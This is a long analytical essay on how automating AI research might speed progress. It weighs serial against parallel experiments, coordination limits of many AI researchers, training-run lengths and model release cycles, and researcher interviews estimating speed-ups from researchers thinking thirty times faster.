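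A model of GPT-4's scale is also large enough for tool use and training from human feedback, so the smaller target partly answers the objection about GPT-2. Experiments on capable models should need less compute over time as well. Greenblatt and Lifland suggested that by the time AI can do all AI research, better algorithms might let a company train a model about as capable as GPT-4 in a week on 100 Nvidia H100 chips. Researchers could then run many experiments that once needed a frontier model, although a method that works only on more capable models would still need larger runs.

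Greenblatt also disagreed with the strongest form of the objection, that findings never carry over to much larger models. He argued that companies still use transformers and mixture-of-experts designs, which researchers developed on far smaller models. The commenter who had stressed failures at larger scale agreed that such gains accumulate, but thought each new one needed more resources than the last.

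## Running experiments in parallel or in sequence

While she waits sixteen hours for the learning-rate experiment's scores, a researcher can work on another project, run several variants of the experiment in parallel, or start a follow-up. Any of these gets more done in a week. But if a question takes ten experiments to answer, and each depends on the result of the last, she may still have to wait for ten runs in a row.

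### Working through the wait

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, relates how many experiments are running to how quickly they finish. Over a long enough period,

$$\text{experiments in flight} = \text{completion rate} \times \text{turnaround},$$

where an experiment is in flight from submission until its result is ready. Suppose the learning-rate researcher could work around the clock. With one project, she thinks for eight hours, waits for sixteen and completes one cycle a day. With three projects in rotation, she always has one to think about while the other two run, so she completes three cycles a day. Little's law gives the same picture: three a day, at two thirds of a day each, means two in flight.

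A researcher who thinks thirty times faster needs only 16 minutes of thinking per cycle. She could keep 61 projects going, with 60 experiments running at once, and complete 90 cycles a day. But the extra projects wouldn't make any single project faster. Each would still get a result only every 16.3 hours, so ten experiments in a row would take almost seven days.

The company would also need enough chips for 60 experiments. If it can run only ten at a time, and each takes twelve hours, it can't complete more than twenty a day however fast its researchers think.

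SkyPilot, which makes a tool for launching jobs on shared chips, ran Karpathy's AutoResearch program with 16 GPUs instead of one. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, completed about 90 experiments an hour, compared with ten on a single GPU. Each experiment took about six minutes, including setup and thinking, so only nine were in progress on average, and nearly half of the GPUs were probably idle at any time. With all 16 busy, the agent could have completed 160 an hour.

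SkyPilot reports that the agent reached its best score in eight hours, nine times faster than the 72 hours one GPU would have taken. The 72-hour figure comes from a simulation and, at ten experiments an hour, allows for about as many experiments as the parallel agent completed. An agent that saw every result before choosing its next experiment might have needed fewer, or it might have got stuck and needed more. The ninefold gain is therefore better evidence about throughput than about how long the research had to take.

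Launching follow-ups early can shorten a chain of dependent experiments, but the number of experiments grows quickly. If the result of one 16-hour test decides which of two others should come next, the team could run all three at once and have its answer in 16 hours instead of 32, though one experiment would be wasted. With two options at each step, covering every branch takes seven experiments for a three-step chain and 1,023 for a ten-step chain.

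Launching only the follow-up the researcher expects to need takes fewer experiments than launching every possible follow-up. If she predicts the first result correctly 80% of the time, the two steps take an average of 19.2 hours and 2.2 experiments, instead of two experiments. Faster thinking makes this approach more attractive, because preparing an unneeded follow-up wastes minutes instead of a day.

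### The same chips, together or one at a time

Adding projects and follow-ups takes extra chips. A team with a fixed number of chips can also choose how many experiments share them. Suppose a cluster can run eight experiments side by side in eight hours, or run them one at a time, with all the chips on each, in one hour each. The chips are busy for eight hours either way. Suppose also that each round needs 16 hours of human thinking, whether it contains one experiment or eight. With $r$ rounds and a serial speed of $s$, the eight results take

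$$\frac{16r}{s} + 8$$

hours.

| Rounds | Experiments per round | Hours at human speed | At $s$ = 30 | At $s$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 72 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 136 | 12.3 | 9.3 |

At human speed, running the experiments in sequence takes nearly six days, compared with one day for the batch, so a person has a strong reason to run the batch. For a researcher who thinks thirty times faster, working in sequence adds less than four hours and gives her seven chances to use one result in choosing the next experiment. She would still finish in about half the time a person needs for the batch.

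Running experiments in sequence looks especially bad for people in this example because it assumes that every round takes sixteen hours of thinking. If a single experiment needed only two hours of thinking, a person would finish in 24 hours whether they ran the experiments in sequence or in parallel.

It also assumes that eight times as many chips make a run eight times shorter. In the earlier learning-rate example, communication between chips would limit the speedup to a factor of 5.3, so each run would take an hour and a half instead of an hour. A researcher at thirty times human speed would then need 16.4 hours to do the eight runs in sequence, nearly twice as long as running them all at once. Two rounds of four would take only 9.7 hours. If the team used the extra chips to raise the batch size far above the critical batch size, each run would also need more computation.

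*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) estimates this trade-off for an image-recognition model that took 24 days to train on one GPU of the time. To keep at least 75% of the ideal speed-up, a team would use at most 16 GPUs per run, which would cut the training time to about two days. With 128 GPUs, the team could train eight such models at once. Using all 128 on one model would finish it sooner but waste much more of the GPUs' capacity.

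Product designers face the same choice with prototypes. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, considered a designer with $N$ candidates, exactly one of which is right. Each test costs $c$, and each round of tests costs $c_\tau$ in delay. The best number of rounds is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2cN}{c_\tau}},$$

so expensive tests favour sequence and slow ones favour batches. Suppose there are 60 equally likely candidates, and a day's delay costs as much as ten tests. If each round takes 24 hours, 16 of them thinking, the designer should test 30 candidates, then 20, then the last ten, stopping when she finds the right one. At ten times human speed, a round takes 9.6 hours and its delay costs as much as four tests. The best plan is then five rounds, of 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 candidates. On average she needs 37 tests instead of 42.

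This model assumes that tests are always right and that there is enough equipment to test a whole batch at once. Loch and colleagues found that noisy tests make batches more attractive, because the designer learns less by waiting for each result. Most of the benefit of running experiments in sequence may also come from the first few rounds. The economist Scherer, in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that companies do best by combining parallel and successive attempts, but that allowing more than two successive periods adds little profit.

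### When a batch can replace several rounds

Some searches that look sequential can be run in parallel. To find one faulty change among 64, the team in the earlier example halved the list six times, waiting for each result before choosing the next test. It could instead number the changes from 0 to 63 in binary and plan all six tests in advance. The first test would include every change whose first binary digit is 1, the second every change whose second digit is 1, and so on. The pattern of failures gives the faulty change's number in binary. With enough chips to run all six tests at once, the search takes sixteen hours instead of four days.

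That plan works because the team knows there is exactly one fault and that every test will detect it. When results are noisy, a team has to repeat experiments, and early results can tell it which ones are worth repeating. Mathematicians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has $K$ machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts and $T$ plays. Her regret is how much less she expects to win than if she had played the best machine every time:

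$$R_T = T\mu^\star - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t,$$

where $\mu^\star$ is the best machine's average payout and $\mu_t$ is that of the machine she chose on play $t$.

In the batched version, she has to commit to a whole batch of plays before seeing any of its results. Doctors do much the same when they treat groups of patients in a clinical trial, a case that *Batched bandit problems* (2015) analysed for two treatments. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of options. They proved that with $M$ batches, the lowest regret she can guarantee in the worst case grows as

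$$\sqrt{K}\;T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With no limit on the number of batches, it grows as $\sqrt{KT}$. The table shows the part that depends on $T$ for 10,000 plays.

| Batches | Power of $T$ | Value for 10,000 plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 464 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 193 |
| 4 | 0.533 | 136 |
| 5 | 0.516 | 116 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 100 |

With four or five batches, the gambler does nearly as well as if she saw every outcome before the next play. In each batch but the last, she plays every remaining machine equally often, then drops those that are clearly worse than the best one. She spends the last batch on the machine that looks best. Choosing the batch sizes as results come in, instead of fixing them at the start, hardly helps.

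She needs more batches to take full advantage of easier problems, where one machine is clearly better than the others. The number of batches needed then grows roughly with the logarithm of $T$, which is about nine for 10,000 plays. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proved that once the number of batches exceeds some fixed multiple of that logarithm, seeing every result immediately can reduce regret by at most a constant factor.

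Gao and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed list of options whose average payouts never change and differ by no more than a set amount, with independent, normally distributed noise in each result. Regret adds up the losses from every play, which makes sense when each play is a patient in a trial. A research team mostly cares about the best method it ends up with, and can tolerate many bad experiments. The theorem is still useful for showing that thousands of experiments don't necessarily need thousands of rounds.

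Tuning the settings of a training program comes close to these assumptions, because the team can list the settings in advance. With the early-stopping method described earlier, the team has to wait for the slowest run in each round before it can drop the worse half. Li and colleagues removed that wait with asynchronous successive halving (ASHA). Whenever a chip becomes free, ASHA continues a run that ranks near the top of those that have reached the same stage so far. If there is none, it starts a run with new settings.

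Because ASHA acts on incomplete rankings, it sometimes continues a run that later turns out to be mediocre. Li and colleagues estimate that this happens to about $\sqrt{n}$ of the first $n$ runs, or about 30 in 1,000, so the share of mistakes shrinks as the search grows. But not waiting for complete rankings means that a search with enough chips can produce a fully trained model in about the time of one full training run.

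In one image-recognition test, 25 workers reached the target accuracy in under 25 minutes, compared with about 700 minutes for a single worker. On an easier task the speedup was only tenfold, because even a sequential search found a good setting within a few hundred tries. With 500 workers, ASHA found good settings for a language model in roughly the time of one full run. Nobody has to think between ASHA's rounds, so a faster researcher could have shortened these searches only by giving it better settings to try or by speeding up the training itself.

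### When each result suggests the next experiment

In more open-ended research, the team has no complete list of options at the start. SkyPilot's agent began by testing settings such as the learning rate and the amount of text per step. After about 200 experiments, it tried six widths for the model's layers in one wave and found that widening the model helped more than any earlier change. It then spent hundreds of experiments retuning the settings for the wider model.

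A team could in principle test every combination of settings in one batch, but with six widths and three values for each of five other settings, that would take 1,458 experiments. Choosing the width first and then testing every combination of the other settings takes 249, in two rounds. Even the larger batch would include only ideas the team already had, so if a result suggested a new kind of model, experiments on that model would still have to wait for the result.

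Results from AIRA2, Meta's system of AI agents that enter machine learning competitions, give some idea of how much it helps to learn from one experiment before running the next. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 30 past contests and scored it by the average percentage of human entrants it would have beaten. After 72 hours, eight agents that built on one another's solutions scored 76.0. Eight agents that started from scratch on every attempt scored 65.2, only slightly more than the 63.5 scored by a single agent that built on its own earlier solutions, despite using eight times as many GPUs.

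Working entirely in sequence also did worse than combining the two approaches. Eight agents working for three hours scored 59.9, while one agent working for 24 hours, with the same total GPU time, scored 56.8. The gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that the lone agent got stuck refining one kind of solution. Their fitted formula implies that the best number of agents and the best working time both grow with the square root of the total GPU time. For 24 GPU-hours, that means about four agents working for six hours, and for 144 GPU-hours, about nine agents working for sixteen hours.

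These results don't settle the choice in the fixed-compute example, because each AIRA2 agent always had one GPU. The lone agent got more time, but its experiments ran no faster. A fairer test of running experiments in sequence would let one agent use all eight GPUs to finish each experiment sooner, and let it think fast enough to keep them in use.

Parallel agents may also come up with a wider range of ideas. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes agents that tried to improve the training of a small language model by splitting into three teams, which worked on the model's design, the training schedule and the rule for adjusting the model. The first improvement they found changed the order of a calculation inside the model, an idea that a single agent hadn't proposed in any of its 100 attempts. This is one comparison, and a single agent might also have found the idea if instructed to explore more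 widely. A very fast agent could explore all three directions itself.

Some agents have had trouble running experiments in parallel. In tests for *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent that could launch several training runs at once started three, got back empty logs and spent its time debugging. It got worse results than agents that ran one experiment at a time. SkyPilot's agent managed 16 GPUs without these problems, so this looks like a weakness of particular agents and tools.

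### How many researchers can work at once

If AI can do all of AI research, a company could run a huge number of copies. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argued in July 2026 that this may accelerate progress less than standard economic models predict. Those models assume that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the effort already is. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

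The serial depth of experiments, which extra chips can't reduce, limits AI research, and so does the need for coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell calls the tools that make this possible "parallelization technology". In his model, the effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can put to use. If a company had a million AI researchers but could coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 would add nothing until coordination improved.

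The pace of progress after automation depends on how fast the capacity for parallel work grows. If this capacity keeps up with the available research effort, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If it grows more slowly than the effort but faster than the technology the research is improving, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

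Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs without years of training. That could bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Using the same chips to make each researcher faster would avoid some of the coordination, though experiments that depend on earlier results would still have to run in sequence.

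Nobody yet knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. In an accompanying paper, he also suggests studying the history of improvements to such a model. Improvements that work independently could have been found at the same time, while those that help only in combination probably had to come in sequence.

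*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment close to the first proposal. Agents had twelve hours on tasks such as writing fast GPU code and formalising proofs, and those on the same team could read and post notes on a shared forum. On all four tasks where very large teams were tested, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and on ten of twelve tasks they also beat 100 agents working alone.

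Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ independent attempts scores about

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

on average when $N$ is large. Sharing discoveries raises the mean, while having several teams gives more chances of an unusually good result. One big team gets only one chance. The best team size in these tests was well below 100, but the agents used a fairly small model and a simple forum, and better tools for coordination could raise it. The tasks also had automatic scoring, which makes it easy to keep the best of many attempts.

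On one of these tasks, giving each agent more time helped surprisingly little. An agent's average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to only 52.7 after twelve, while a pair working for six hours, at the same total cost, raised the average by 5.4 points. By contrast, *The Novelty Bottleneck* argues that in the most original research, new insights come one after another, so only faster thinking can speed them up. At a hundred times human speed, a year of such thinking would take under four days, not counting the wait for experiments. The argument depends on the model's assumption that novel work can't be divided. The results from Wang and colleagues don't refute it, since tuning a solution against an automatic score may need few new insights.

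In his exchange with Greenblatt, Davidson considered a formula in which the need to work in sequence limits progress even when computing power is plentiful:

$$\text{AI progress per week} = \log\left(1000 + L^{0.5} \times E^{0.5}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research labour and $E$ is the number of experiments, which he had earlier counted as near-frontier experiments. The logarithm makes gains roughly proportional to $\sqrt{LE}$ at first and then increasingly small. Taken literally, the formula gives some progress with no research at all, but subtracting $\log 1000$ fixes that:

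$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{LE}}{1000}\right).$$

With the number of experiments fixed, ten times as much progress takes about 110 times as much labour if $\sqrt{LE}$ starts at 10, and about a million times as much if it starts at 1,000. Whether AI research is already close to the limit therefore depends on the constant in the formula.

Davidson doubted the formula because its constant would have to be just right for research to gain a lot between a company of slow-thinking aliens and today's OpenAI, but little between today's OpenAI and superintelligence. He also noted that the same formula, applied to other sciences, implies that more research effort eventually becomes useless, which has never happened in practice. And he thought it underestimated how much AI could improve and shorten experiments. He still expected the need to run experiments in sequence to slow progress somewhat, and noted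 that Greenblatt's main argument, about the past growth of computing power, didn't address this.

The comparison with other sciences may be weaker than it looks. Their research effort grew over decades, which left time to develop better instruments and ways of working together. Trammell thinks this is why the capacity for parallel work has usually kept up with research effort, and that a sudden surge of AI researchers could outrun it. Davidson's point about shorter experiments is harder to dismiss. His formula counts experiments but ignores how long each one takes and whether its result can inform the next, so it gives the same value for eight one-hour runs in sequence as for one eight-hour batch.

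## Full training runs and the time between model generations

Faster experiments don't immediately improve the AI researchers running them. If the learning-rate experiment succeeds, its result is used in a full training run, which trains a new leading model from scratch. The AI researchers improve only when that run ends and the new model takes over their work.

Suppose a company does one 90-day full run after another and fixes its methods at the start of each. A finding made at a random time would take an average of 135 days to reach a finished model, with 45 days until the next run starts and 90 days for that run to finish. Cutting the research cycle from 24 hours to 16 would barely shorten this delay. But it would let the team include more findings in each generation of models, so progress can speed up even if new generations arrive no more often.

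### Starting now or waiting

Epoch AI estimates that training times grow 1.4-fold a year, based on 38 language models that were each among the five largest of their time. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. If the trend has continued, the longest runs lasted roughly seven months by late 2026. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around May 2027 (with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029) and thinks that runs longer than that would make little economic sense.

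The nine-month limit comes from a model that Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) set out in *The longest training run*. A company wants a finished model by time $T$ and has to choose a starting time, $S$. Chips and algorithms improve at a combined rate $g$, but the run keeps the ones it started with. By the deadline, its effective computation (the amount of computation adjusted for how well the company uses it) is proportional to

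$$e^{gS}\,(T - S).$$

Starting a training run later gives it better chips and algorithms but leaves less time to train. The best length for a run is $1/g$, where $g$ is the continuous annual rate of improvement. Sevilla and colleagues calculated 3.6 years when they counted only better chips, and 1.2 years when they also counted better algorithms. Epoch AI's newer estimates are that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as cost-effective, which gives 8.6 months.

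A training run slightly shorter or longer than the best length loses little. With the newer estimates, a run of six or twelve months that ended on the same date would get about 94% as much effective computation as the best run, and a three-month run would get 67%. Faster software progress shortens the best length considerably. If algorithms became twice as efficient every month, the best run would last only about six weeks.

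*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, written during a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the model on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which ruled out only the strictest of the model's limits. But companies didn't seem to choose their run lengths as the model assumes. On average, they used chips that were two and a half years out of date, and shorter runs didn't use better chips than longer ones. New chips came out only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually didn't make better chips available. The model also leaves out the value the chips still have after the run ends.

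Epoch AI replied that the limit was still plausible. It thought developers mostly weighed the gains from further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. The problems with the chip data matter less for a software intelligence explosion, because only the software improves. Whether companies would adjust their training runs to software progress matters more, and researchers who replied to the students said such progress was too hard to predict.

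### Why training runs have to get shorter

Davidson asked whether long training runs would prevent a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research improves technology but each further improvement is harder to find. In a simple version, software quality $A$ grows with cumulative research $R$ as $A = R^r$. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research per day, so $R$ grows at a rate proportional to $A$. The growth rate of software is then proportional to

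$$A^{\,1-1/r}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, progress accelerates, and its pace doubles after every $N = r/(r-1)$ doublings of software. Davidson's rough estimate of $N$ is 5, which corresponds to $r = 1.25$, but he thought it could be as low as 2 or above 10. With $N = 5$, if the first five doublings took four months, the next five would take two months and the five after that one month. The total would never exceed eight months, however many doublings followed. In the model, software becomes infinitely good at eight months, but real software would reach a limit before then.

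Davidson then added retraining. Researchers improve the software, train a new model with it, and start again with the new model's help. To double the pace of this loop, both steps have to take half as long. Five doublings of software halve the research time. A sixth halves the training time, because the company uses it to train an equally capable model with half the computation on the same chips. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after one doubling of software, retraining raises that to two.

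With runs fixed at 90 days, ten generations would take at least 900 days. If each run took half as long as the last, starting from 90 days, any number of runs would take less than 180 days in total. Even if each were only 10% shorter, the total would stay under 900 days. Runs can't keep shrinking indefinitely, because each training step takes a minimum time. Davidson acknowledged that retraining could slow progress much more if companies can't divide the work among enough chips. But he also assumed that research stops while a model trains, which makes the loop slower than it would be in practice.

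### Why the simulation gives a longer delay

Davidson also built a spreadsheet simulation. It begins just after a company has used $10^{29}$ arithmetic operations over 100 days to train an AI that can do all AI research. The company then uses half of that computing power to find better algorithms and half to keep training the AI. Better algorithms make new training more effective but can't improve the training already done. After 60 days, each new operation does as much as four did at the start, but the AI's total effective training has grown by only about 60%.

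For comparison, he ran a version in which every improvement takes effect immediately. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A software intelligence explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that, unless the parameters are extreme, the explosion lasts more than ten months with a 100-day first run and more than seven months with a 30-day one. The bottom row is one of the extreme cases, and it also assumes that software initially doubles about every two weeks.

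These delays are much longer than the 20% in the theoretical analysis because that analysis assumes companies shorten their runs as software progress speeds up. Under that assumption, a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days by the time progress is ten times faster than in 2025. The simulation starts at roughly that tenfold pace, but with runs that still take 100 or 30 days. Davidson therefore expects retraining to matter more if AI takes over research suddenly than if it does so gradually.

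Progress by late 2026 looks more gradual. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But the theory also requires training runs to have shortened, and in Epoch AI's data they were getting longer. If companies don't reverse that trend before AI takes over the research, the simulation's longer delays are the better guide.

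Davidson described the work as rough. For instance, the note gives 100-fold growth in effective training over the first 200 days in one place, but its table implies 13-fold. The simulation also allows faster progress than its subject suggests, because the AI improves a little every day rather than only when a new model finishes training from scratch.

### Giving up computation to finish sooner

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example of how a company might shorten its runs. Suppose the last run took 60 days, and training has since become 30 times as efficient. A two-day run would only reproduce the last model, while another 60-day run would give the next model 30 times as much effective training. A 20-day run would give it ten times as much and finish 40 days sooner than the 60-day run.

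Whether the company should give up a factor of three to save 40 days depends on how fast algorithms are improving. At Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold gain per year, the company would lose a year of algorithmic progress, which is a bad trade. If training efficiency doubled every 30 days, the company would lose 48 days of progress, and the trade would be nearly even. If efficiency doubled every two weeks, the company would lose 22 days of progress, and the shorter run would clearly be better. The new model would also start helping with research 40 days earlier. This suggests that companies had little reason to shorten their runs at the old pace of progress but would have a strong reason to do so in an intelligence explosion.

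### Improving a model without a full run

A company can also improve its AI researchers by training an existing model further, for example with reinforcement learning on research tasks, instead of training a new one from scratch. In a LessWrong discussion of *The longest training run*, a commenter pointed out that teams regularly save their runs and can resume them with better learning methods. A new model design would usually still need a full run.

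Better prompts, better software tools and many of the changes that make a model run faster can take effect the same day. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual improvements of this kind, including extra training after the main run, often helped as much as a fivefold increase in training computation, though only on particular kinds of task. A few helped about as much as a 100-fold increase. An informal estimate suggests that the amount of text a dollar buys from models of similar ability has doubled about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

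Davidson thought that large enough gains from these methods could allow a very fast intelligence explosion without retraining. In his simulation without retraining, every improvement takes effect at once, which is the extreme case. If some improvements need a new model and others don't, the time should fall between the results with and without retraining. It is unclear how far companies can improve one model before they need another full run.

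### What happens between releases

Companies release models much more often than they could complete full runs one after another. Sina's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a survey by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of five American and four Chinese developers. Between April and September 2026, they released new high-performance models every 44 days on average, a third of the earlier interval. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counts releases from seven companies together and reports an average gap of eight days in the first half of 2026, down from 38 in 2023. At that rate, each company was releasing a model about every 55 days.

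Many of these releases are probably updates to existing models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after GPT-5.4, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) describes models as evolving through continuous, incremental changes. The investor Tunguz counted only large gains on an index of model ability and found a median of about 3.5 months between them. He also found no upward trend in the number of releases after November 2025. He measured the time between gains across the whole industry, so a single company may take longer between large gains.

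The time from training to release has varied widely. A commenter on *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* recalls that GPT-4's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, ended in August 2022, about seven months before the model's release. Enterprise DNA (2026) repeats a report that OpenAI finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud on 24 March 2026. If Spud was GPT-5.5, it was released 30 days later. However, the date is second-hand and may refer to a later stage of training.

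Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had to fit in safety evaluations, attempts to misuse the model for hacking or biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early users (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). The outside evaluator SecureBio tested two versions of the model over eight days in April, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Most of the recent outside tests it lists lasted between a few days and three weeks. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. Miclchen compiled the timelines with an AI model and checked only some of them.

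Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Four weeks would take up nearly two thirds of a 44-day release cycle if the company did nothing else in the meantime. But this testing doesn't have to slow the company's own research, because its researchers can start using the new model before its public release.

Delaying a training run affects the company's own AI researchers too. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He considered six weeks very substantial, given that the leading American companies are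 rarely more than a few months apart. Researchers can keep improving their methods during a delay, so the next model may lose less than six weeks of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes legal speed limits to stop AI development from becoming fully self-improving.

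## Expected gains from researchers thirty or fifty times faster

Nobody can yet run a company whose researchers all think thirty or fifty times faster than people, so estimates of how fast it would progress rely on informed guesses. Two of the best-known estimates come from interviews with AI researchers and from a thought experiment about a company with very slow employees.

### Five researchers imagine an automated company

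Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, which have the same skills but think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, its computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate, and the copies run on additional chips, so they don't reduce the computing power available for experiments.

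The researchers first picked a real project that had taken them at least a month and estimated how long the imagined company would need to do it. They then estimated how quickly the company would make the progress that normally takes three, ten or thirty years, though some chose other periods. Finally, the interviewers went through a list of ways to get more out of experiments. The table shows the answers as speed-ups, and its last three columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

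| Researcher | One project | Overall pace, by years of normal progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 (3 years), 2–2.5 (10 years), 3 (30 years) | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 (5 years) | 1.5–2 | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8–11, perhaps far more | 20 (60 years) | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 (3 years), 2.5–3.3 (10 years) | 2–5 | 2–5 | "Massively" faster |
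| 5 | No figure | 3 (3 years), 5–10 (10 years) | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 |

Forethought summarises the overall speed-up as a factor of between 2 and 20, with the low end slightly above Researcher 1's lowest answer. Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments already queue for computing power, so much more labour wouldn't bring enormous gains.

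The researchers disagreed most about the gains from sharing chips and staff better between teams: one expected 5% and another expected tenfold to hundredfold. Their estimates for smaller runs also varied widely, from 5% to tenfold. Coding time usually limits how many small experiments get run, so fast coders could run many more, but that helps only if the results carry over to large models. On experiment design, one researcher thought that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than all the rest, so an AI that picked more of those could gain a lot.

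The value of avoiding bugs depends partly on what counts as a bug. Coding errors waste little time in large runs, because researchers find most of them in smaller runs first. But one interviewee also counted experiments that answer a misguided question as bugs, and expected a significant gain from avoiding those.

Some researchers pointed to work that fast AI workers could do with few experiments, such as writing better prompts and tools for existing models, training many specialised versions of them, or producing high-quality text for the next model to learn from. One researcher expected the company to put much of its new labour into getting more chips, for instance by hiring out its AI workers.

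The answers for different periods aren't always consistent. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress in under four months but ten years of progress in three or four years, so the last seven years of progress would go only about twice as fast as normal. Computing power could explain this, because in the scenario it grows with calendar time, and a company that makes three years of progress in four months has hardly any more chips than when it started. Researcher 5 instead expected progress to speed up later, with three years of progress taking a year and ten years of progress taking one or two. If ten years of progress took only one year, the last seven would take no time at all.

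### How much of each project was thinking

The formula for one cycle can be run backwards to find out how much thinking a project must have contained. If thinking thirty times faster gives a speed-up of $S$, and nothing else changes, thinking took up a share

$$\tau = \frac{1 - 1/S}{1 - 1/30}$$

of the original time. Researcher 1's speed-up of 1.5 implies that about 34% of the project was thinking, and Researcher 4's speed-up of 10 implies about 93%. The first project was already close to its ceiling of 1.53, while the other could have gone 14.5 times faster if thinking took no time.

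These shares are probably too high, because the researchers were also imagining thirty copies of everyone and expecting better experiments. If Researcher 4's lowest figures for bugs and design both apply, experiments finish four times sooner, and a tenfold speed-up requires only 69% of the project's time to have been spent thinking. Researcher 1's figures for bugs, design and smaller runs multiply to 1.57, which is already more than the 1.5 for the whole project, so there is no gain left to attribute to faster thinking.

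Researcher 3 saw some chance that an eight-month project would take only two to seven days, a 35- to 120-fold speed-up. Thinking thirty times faster couldn't achieve that even if the project consisted entirely of thinking. The rest of the speed-up would have to come from the copies or from less need for experiments. The formula also counts idle nights and weekends as thinking time if the AI workers would have used them.

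Multiplying the separate gains can exaggerate the total, because the gains overlap. If a better design makes an experiment unnecessary, the team saves nothing more by finding the bug in it. Kokotajlo and Lifland found that the separate estimates typically multiply to about 14, although the researchers' direct answers centre on about 5. Researcher 3's figures, including one for sharing chips and staff better, multiply to at least 400, but that researcher's direct answer was 20.

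Five people are too few to estimate an average reliably. The geometric mean of all the direct answers is about 5, but it falls to 3.6 without Researcher 3. Forethought found the five through its authors' professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviewers also suggested most of the specific gains, which may have influenced the answers.

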